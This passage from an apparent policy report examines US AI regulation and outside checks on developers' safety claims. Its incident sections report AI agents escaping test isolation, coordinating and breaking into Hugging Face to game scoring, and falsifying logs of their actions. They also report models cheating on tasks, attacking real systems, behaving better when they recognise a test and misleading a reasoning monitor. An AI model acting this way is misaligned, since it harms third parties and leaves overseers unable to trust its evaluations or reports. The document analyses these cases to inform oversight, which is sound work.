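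Ball's more important complaint was that nobody knew what a developer had to show, because the administration had no standard for deciding when a powerful model was safe enough for general release. He expected it to keep refusing release until it had one. The testing programme was also classified, so a standard might stay secret. He thought the officials involved had too little experience of frontier AI to write a good standard quickly, and that each week of delay used up part of the short period in which a new model earns back its cost.

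Secret testing can still produce good evidence, since government experts with access to a model could run their own tests and reach the top rung of the ladder. But a developer that doesn't know the requirements can't collect the right evidence, and the public can't tell whether the government refused a model because it found something dangerous or because it had no way to decide. Ball agreed with the administration that the risks were serious, but he objected to a regulator withholding approval without saying what a developer must show to get it.

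### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent it from hacking into systems.
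- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

Unlike SB 53, the accord calls for an outsider to examine whether the controls work. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and neither Mascellino's account nor the later timetable mentions any duty to publish the findings or send them to the government. The accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that falsely claimed to follow it might still be sued under a general law against deceiving the public, such as California's.

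Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" for the board committees to meet and review compliance.

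The auditors are thus due a month before the standards. An auditor who starts work in December can learn how a company's systems work but, without standards to compare them with, can't yet judge whether they are good enough. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will help write the criteria for their own audits. Light-sport aircraft manufacturers also help write their own standards, but the FAA must accept those standards.

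### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July 2026, would turn several of these voluntary practices into federal law. Developers would have to provide model cards (similar to system cards), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. The requirements would vary with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and the bill ties coverage to how much a company spends on AI research and development.

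The bill would also let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict its work on a model, or its internal use of one, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring. This emergency power would help only if the secretary learned about the danger in time, so the bill's audits and incident reports are just as important.

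As introduced, the bill was meant to replace differing state rules with national ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, an original co-sponsor, has been reworking it. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, so Illinois could probably keep an audit rule tougher than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump could veto the bill.

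Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Before releasing a covered model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. They would have to do so again after substantial changes. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

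The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. A developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from the open-ended waiting that Ball described and gives the government a reason to hire enough staff. But a model could also reach the public without a completed review because the reviewers were busy, as a new helicopter can under MOSAIC when the FAA lacks the resources for an audit.

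Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He may be right about weapons, where the most useful tests might involve classified knowledge. Clearances matter less for checking whether a developer followed its own framework or reported all its test results. An auditor could do that with ordinary access to the company's records.

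Other proposals would add tests or penalties without a full approval system. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would let people sue developers and operators over hacking by AI agents. Such liability would give developers more to lose from a false claim, but it would not show regulators in advance which claims were false.

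### The instruments on the ladder

The table gives the highest rung that each instrument provides for, assuming everyone complies. The rungs, from first to fourth, are a bare statement, a file that the regulator may demand, reviewed evidence and an independent result. Developers may offer more than an instrument requires.

| Instrument | Who outside the developer gets the evidence | Rung |
|---|---|---|
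| SB 53, California (in force) | The public sees summaries; the attorney general can subpoena more in an investigation | First, or second during an investigation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | The public sees the framework; a state office receives incident reports | First, or second during an investigation |
| SB 315, Illinois (audits from 2028) | An independent auditor | Third |
| SB 813, California (2025 draft) | A private certifier, for developers that seek certification | Third, or fourth if the certifier runs tests |
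| AB 1405, California (2025 draft) | Nobody, because it regulates auditors and does not require audits | None of its own |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (Commission powers since August 2026) | The AI Office, and experts whom the Commission appoints | Second by law, third if officials review the file, fourth if they test the model |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 (voluntary) | Federal agencies, before release | Fourth, if the developer takes part and the agencies run tests |
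| White House accord (voluntary) | An external auditor, who reports to the company's board | Third |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Independent auditors; the government receives incident reports | Third |
| American AI Security Act (pending) | The NSA, before release | Third, or fourth if the NSA runs its own tests; no completed review if it misses the deadline |

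## How well have AI developers' safety claims held up?

In 2026 several outside groups tested frontier models or examined developers' internal records, so some of the companies' claims can now be compared with other evidence. Outsiders confirmed some claims, contradicted others, and could not check the rest. Outsiders can't calculate an error rate from this record like the one testers calculated for electrical goods in European shops, because developers mostly chose which claims could be examined, and several of the claims that failed did so because of accidents.

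### Claims that outsiders confirmed

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI had made its research at least 1.5 times as fast, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks inside the company examining the same question. It found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

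The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but both suggest a large effect. METR's estimate isn't fully independent, because Anthropic supplied the data and the scores come from its own version of a public index. The review was still more informative than the staff's impressions. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average, which would be a poor guide to how fast the models were improving.

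Anthropic also says that external testers agreed with its finding on Opus 5.5's abilities in AI research. This supports the finding, but a company's summary of someone else's test is weaker evidence than the tester's own report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more mixed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The disagreement matters because such a threshold is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

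### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, found that people can solve every game. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed that the model "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9 per cent.

ARC Prize ran the test itself and published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for keeping track of earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations.

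Both figures are correct. The lower one is the right figure for comparing Astra with other models, and the higher one shows what Astra can do with the tools OpenAI built for it. Comparing the higher figure with another model's score on the standard harness overstates Astra's lead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage, like much of the press, did this when it compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. That comparison made Astra's score look 13 times as high as Sol's, but on the same harness it was about 8 times as high.

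The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning off, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the harness with OpenAI's features, 34 percentage points above its best result in the standard harness. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning off but 17.5 per cent at the "low" setting. A tester who tried only the low setting would have reported less than a third of Astra's best score in that harness.

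ARC Prize also said it was not claiming Astra had reached artificial general intelligence, since the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals.

A score can also depend on what the tester counts as success. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. For instance, the model sometimes extracted hidden answers instead of solving the task. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

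| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model can do the task honestly. Leaving out those attempts avoids that problem, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most here. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

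METR still concluded that Sol did not reach the "critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR's own test had broken down, so it had to rely on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI, the developer of the model, had shared. METR's researchers expect such problems to grow. In November they reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

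### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Developers often test a model's hacking abilities with its usual safeguards switched off, to find out the most it can do. This is safe only if the model can't reach real systems. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its tests "run in a highly isolated environment". In the same post, it disclosed that its models had got out of that environment and broken into Hugging Face.

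OpenAI had tested and validated the isolation before the Hugging Face incident. But in late May, one of its teams saw an AI agent leaving messages for other agents, which it was not supposed to be able to do, and found cases of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests. The people in charge of the repairs did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

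OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. This was a quick response to the alert, but eight weeks had passed since the first signs.

OpenAI already had software that reads its models' written reasoning and flags misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

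Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could still get a passing score. In its first account, OpenAI had written that the models were after the test's solutions. The reviewers' explanation is arguably worse news for a regulator, because a model that games the scoring undermines the evidence for every other claim about it.

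OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to review only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), though they also examined a little material from late June. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The reviewers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, with about 285 transcripts of agents' work. They went back twice, ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, and revised their findings substantially each time, so a two-day review would have been less reliable.

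The reviewers had too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases the reviewers found were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, reviewers of AI agents' records have to consider whether the agents altered them, while inspectors of a drone company's flight logs don't have to consider whether the drone itself did.

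### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler failure. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, and believed this itself, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment. Anthropic found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a model had got into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total.

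Anthropic found these cases within a day, began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. The earliest case dated from April, and the office of US Representative Casar complained that it had gone undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the problem.

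Preparing for METR's outside review exposed an error in Anthropic's count before the review began. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident that its search had missed. The incident had occurred in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It was partly reassured that the newest model had stopped when it recognised that its target was real. In September, after a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When it reran the newest model from earlier points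 in the incident, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computer systems. Anthropic had audited the model before release, and its system cards honestly reported what the tests had found, including milder versions of this behaviour. But the audits had not revealed the risk of misconduct this severe.

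Outside testers can make the same kind of mistake. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Mythos 5 in a faulty environment when the model tried to attack a real software project (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The attack failed. AISI found that in reruns the model continued even after receiving information that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic reran the incident from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 per cent of the time, while three other models did so 0 to 13 per cent of the time. This difference suggests that the faulty environment was only part of the cause.

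### Failures that the companies reported themselves

Much of this evidence is public because the companies released it. Anthropic could have kept quiet about the fourth incident, since nobody outside the company seems to have been looking for it. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Anthropic also reported that its models had tried to break into or interfere with US government websites, and that one had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

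In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also disclosed in the report that its filters against help with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' chats with its models for about eleven months. An outsider who read only the company's public descriptions of its safeguards would have had little chance of discovering this.

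In at least one case, OpenAI has also taken bad test results seriously enough to give up a major product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was permitted to do in internal tests.

These disclosures are to the companies' credit, but they don't show that self-reporting can replace outside checks. OpenAI disclosed its failure after its victim had gone public, and Anthropic then searched its own records. Without Hugging Face's security team, both companies might have learned of their failures much later.

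### What reviewers could see and publish

Developers decided how much each outside reviewer could see and kept some control over what the reviewer published. METR took part in all four main 2026 reviews described here, on different terms each time. One of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied on a single internal document. The 1.9 figure comes from another, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

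| Review | What the reviewers could see | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June (METR) | The model, its written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to questions | Had to approve it, and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information |
| Hugging Face incident, August (Wijk and colleagues) | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and OpenAI's researchers, but not the main model | Redact non-public information, apart from the general terms of the review |
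| Anthropic on misalignment, October (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto it or redact any part, though Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Anthropic on AI research, November (METR) | Internal data, scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

METR had some of the best access in the last review, but readers were least able to check its reasoning there, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work". He argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risks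 that worried METR. This is a serious argument, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR as a buyer trusts a certifier. According to the Hugging Face review, METR takes no payment from developers for such work, so it has less to lose by displeasing them than the Gujarat auditors had, though it still needs them to grant access for future reviews.

METR warned readers not to treat its test of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight. The test also shows how a reviewer can be wrong because a developer is wrong about itself. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed Sol's cheating and shared internal incidents, since this suggested that the company would also detect more dangerous behaviour. But when METR published that view on 26 June, agents were already misusing OpenAI's research systems, in tests that the company's best monitors didn't cover.

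Outsiders could not check some other claims at all. OpenAI says its model was more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when a later test ran it with ChatGPT's instructions and software. If true, this would be an important defence of its public products, but OpenAI had excluded safeguards from the outside review. OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra as "our most aligned model". That compares Astra only with OpenAI's own earlier models, including one that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the claim could be true even if Astra were unsafe.

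### Scorecards

Few safety promises get close scrutiny, so researchers score companies on what they publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues graded 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

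The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed. A company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing about it, and one that described poor security in detail might score well. The scores therefore measure whether outsiders can tell that a company kept its promise. The FAA's visits to light-sport manufacturers measured the same thing.

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated the quality of the promises in twelve companies' safety frameworks, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. These low scores may partly reflect the choice of criteria, since a young industry can't yet estimate risks as precisely as an airline can. The scores also don't show whether the companies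 follow their frameworks.

The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, partly through a questionnaire sent to companies, and eight outside experts graded the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or worse. No company got higher than a D for preparing for the most extreme risks.

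Different experts could reasonably have given different grades, and a company can get a good overall grade despite a dangerous weakness in one area. The two companies with the best grades both had models that broke into other organisations' systems the following year. According to Axios, so did Meta, one of the five companies with the lowest grades. These incidents can't show whether the ranking was right, because other companies may have had similar ones that they didn't look for or report. But the index graded policies and practices visible from outside the companies, so it didn't cover the faults in the test environments.

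### When a test finds nothing

Even a tester with full access and no conflict of interest faces two problems. The first is elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A tester tries a limited number of set-ups, so the best result it finds is only a lower bound:

best score in the set-ups tried ≤ best score in any set-up.

Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task in all 20 attempts. At 95 per cent confidence, its chance of success per attempt is below about 14 per cent, but this limit applies only to the set-up tested. With better software around it or clearer instructions, the model might succeed most of the time.

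OpenAI complained about its own low benchmark scores in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the leaderboard that current models could not solve the game.

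OpenAI had a reason to look for the missing settings, because it thought the score made its model look bad. A developer has less reason to keep searching when the test is for a dangerous ability, since a low score may spare it expensive safeguards and delays. An outside tester with a few weeks and less knowledge of the model may not find the right settings either. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy.

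The second problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. METR saw substantial signs of this in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will be too optimistic. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but in only 1 per cent of the tests it recognises, and that it recognises 80 per cent of them. Testers will then measure

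0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

If the next version recognises 95 per cent of tests but is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to about 1.5 per cent. The developer could sincerely report that it had almost halved the problem, even though the model's behaviour in real use had not changed.

Awareness of testing can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic ran several models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might have stopped if the target had been real. But Mythos 5 had also written that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems, so such statements are not very reassuring. Anthropic was cautious about applying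 the 30 per cent figure to the real world.

When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the records of the incident, Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of them. That monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, classified the environment as simulated and raised no alarm. Anthropic's real-time monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did catch this kind of behaviour.

METR concluded from its work on GPT-5.6 Sol that it may become more worried if future models misbehave much less in tests, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks evaluators can't distinguish this from a real improvement through ordinary testing before release, and that checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

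## How far should regulators accept AI developers' assurances?

In one paragraph of a system card, a developer may write that it tested a model for two weeks, that the model passed 3 per cent of the tasks, that the model can't help anyone build a weapon, and that the developer will keep watching for misuse. A regulator should treat these as separate claims, because each needs different evidence and nobody can yet produce enough evidence for some of them.

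### Four kinds of claim

Claims about what a company did are the easiest to check. A developer might claim that it tested a particular version of a model with the safety filters off, or that a named committee approved the release. Such events leave traces in logs, minutes and emails, which an auditor with access can compare with the claim. An auditor who sampled Anthropic's records would have had a good chance of finding that its bioweapon filters were not running on contractors' chats. Auditors still have to work out which systems to look at and whether the records are complete.

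A regulator can accept a developer's measurement, such as a test score or the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, only after an outsider has reproduced it. The outsider needs the same version of the model, the same software around it and the same scoring rules, because the software alone accounted for the gap between ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra. How much the regulator can learn about safety from the number depends on how closely the test resembles the danger.

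Developers can support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but they can't prove it with current tests. OpenAI made such a claim when it said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Such a claim is more believable if skilled testers removed the model's safeguards, tried to draw out the ability, including by retraining the model, and still failed. Someone may later find a method that works, so the regulator should record which methods the testers tried and conclude only that it has no reason to doubt the claim.

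No test can confirm that a developer will keep a promise. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the terms OpenAI announced two months later do not meet that pledge. A regulator can rely on a promise only to the extent that a law or contract penalizes breaking it. SB 53 penalizes developers that break their own safety frameworks, although they can still rewrite those frameworks.

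### An agent with 2,000 clean test runs

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells an AI agent that pays companies' bills. The agent is allowed to read invoices and pay approved suppliers. Anything else, such as opening staff emails or changing its own permissions, is out of scope. The developer asks a regulator to let the agent work without human monitoring, citing 2,000 test runs in which it took no out-of-scope action.

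If the true chance of an out-of-scope action is p per run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The regulator wants the highest p at which a clean record would still occur one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the agent completes 2,000 clean runs, meaning runs with no out-of-scope actions, the true rate of such actions could still be as high as 0.15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With customers running the agent 100,000 times a day, that would be up to 150 out-of-scope actions a day. The real number may be zero, but 2,000 runs are too few to establish that. To bring the upper limit down to one a day, the developer would need about 300,000 clean runs.

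Even the figure of 150 depends on the tests being good. If the developer wrote 40 tasks and ran each one 50 times, the results may be closer to 40 independent tests than 2,000, which would raise the upper limit to about 7 per cent. If its monitoring software detects only half of all out-of-scope actions, the limit doubles to 0.3 per cent. And if the agent can recognise a test and behaves better in one, the calculation is a poor guide to real use.

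The regulator can justify allowing more when the evidence is stronger. If it has only the developer's statement, it could let the agent prepare payments as long as a person approves each one. The safeguard is then that person's approval, so the decision doesn't depend on whether the claim about 2,000 runs is true.

Suppose the developer must also keep its test logs and produce them within 15 days of a request. The regulator can then hold the developer to its claim but still hasn't seen the evidence, so it should set a limit that doesn't depend on the failure rate. It might allow 1,000 unsupervised payments a day of up to $100 each, from an account with no access to anything else. If one payment in ten went wrong, the loss would be at most $10,000 a day.

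The regulator can use the figure of 0.15 per cent only if a reviewer reads the logs and confirms that the runs were independent, that the developer left none out, and that they resemble customers' work. If customers' staff can investigate and undo 15 out-of-scope actions a day, the regulator could then allow 10,000 runs a day on the kinds of task that the developer tested.

At the highest level of assurance, an outside evaluator might run its own 30,000 tests, based on real work and unknown to the developer. If the system passed them all, the upper limit on its failure rate would fall to 0.01 per cent, or ten failures a day at 100,000 daily runs, and the same staff could handle the full volume. The regulator still couldn't justify allowing unsupervised, irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a company's records, because up to ten such failures a day would be far too many.

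### Disclosure and voluntary testing

People who accept this reasoning still disagree about who should collect the evidence. Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on safety policy at Anthropic, favours having developers publish what they tested, what they found and what went wrong, so that others can criticise it and the methods can improve with each model. Nobody yet knows which tests predict real harm, so a law that fixed today's tests might hold companies to bad ones for years. Dean Ball was cautious for a similar reason. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he conceded in February 2026 that Americans mostly relied on "faith in the frontier labs", but opposed imposing safety standards at that time because he doubted that policymakers could design them.

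But outsiders learn only from what companies disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that published information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Companies also have good reasons to keep some details secret. Defenders of disclosure can answer that a law can require companies to report failures without telling them how to test, and that outsiders learned a great deal from the break-in at Hugging Face. But that failure was visible and killed nobody, and trial and error is a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone start an epidemic.

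The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, favours outside assessments that developers arrange. A company can grant access within a few weeks, whereas a legislature might take years to require it, and the company's engineers can tell evaluators where to look. OpenAI argues that outside assessors give extra protection against "self-confirmation". For example, anyone can download and modify its gpt-oss-120b model, so OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could make it dangerous by retraining it. METR reviewed how OpenAI had done this and made 17 recommendations. But OpenAI had kept the review's scope narrow, and METR (2025) had to submit its public account to the company for approval.

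A developer that arranges its own assessment can leave out the test it least wants. Supporters of voluntary assessment reply that it produces the methods any later law will need. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing valid tests, which OpenAI hopes will inform new standards, and a group of evaluators has written a first standard, AEF-1. Both documents are useful, but a regulator that can assess a model only when invited still can't require a test the developer has left out.

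### Audits with graded levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now runs a non-profit institute for AI audits, wants outsiders to check developers much as accountants check company finances. An "audit" could mean anything from two weeks of tests to years of inspection, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

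| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, safety documents, past incidents and staff in several departments | Faults in systems they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | By mid-2026, with investment |
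| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027, with large investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027, with large investment |

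At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. After three weeks, they might report that they found no sign that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and compare written policies with what staff do. These checks could reveal that a company had published only its best results. The bill-paying agent needed roughly this level of review before the regulator could use the 0.15 per cent figure.

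At AAL-3, the auditors can follow important decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company must pay for the audit. AAL-4 is based partly on arms treaty verification and is meant to satisfy even a government that expects the company to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company. An audit of a public chatbot might be correct and still miss a riskier model that only employees use, or a customer's version with weaker safeguards. Its findings could also become outdated if the company connects the chatbot to a new tool the next day. They therefore propose that auditors list the conditions each finding depends on, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change.

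The price of an audit is unlikely to be the main obstacle. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The more serious objection is that developers could choose lenient auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade bundles of loans, and a bank that didn't like an honest grade could go to a more lenient agency. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects the same problem with AI auditors, even licensed ones, because the rating agencies also had government approval and any penalty came years after they collected their fees.

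Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They propose a public record of auditors' conflicts of interest, limits on the share of an auditor's income from any one client, waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors and can bar them from auditing. The Gujarat experiment suggests that such changes can work, but its researchers also repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and no public body yet does anything similar for audits of AI developers.

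### Government review before release

Supporters of government review start from the size of the possible harm. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds assume that someone can pay for the damage. Nobody could pay for a catastrophe, so a public authority must be able to test a model and stop its release. Government reviewers don't depend on the developer for fees or for an invitation to return, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons.

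Regulators need a standard, which Ball complained the Trump administration lacked, and enough skilled people. Britain's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, but its American counterpart has substantially less, according to Brundage and colleagues. The best response is to keep the review small. Officials could test only for a few of the worst dangers, publish the evidence they would accept, and work to a deadline.

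Even a good review before release would leave a large gap, because models can cause harm while companies are still testing them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a requirement to get approval before release would not have applied to them. A government that wants to prevent such incidents also needs powers over how companies test and use their models internally.

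### Insurance in place of hired auditors

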